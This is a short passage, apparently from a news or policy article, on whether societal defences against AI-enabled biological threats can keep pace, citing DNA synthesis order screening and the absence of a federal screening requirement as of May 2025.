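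It remains unclear whether defences can be ready in time. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but a hospital may use old equipment for years, and a new vaccine takes months even in an emergency. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an early test, because Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all suggest it and it wouldn't require restricting AI. Yet in May 2025, three months after OpenAI's warning about biological threats, no federal law required every American supplier to screen orders.
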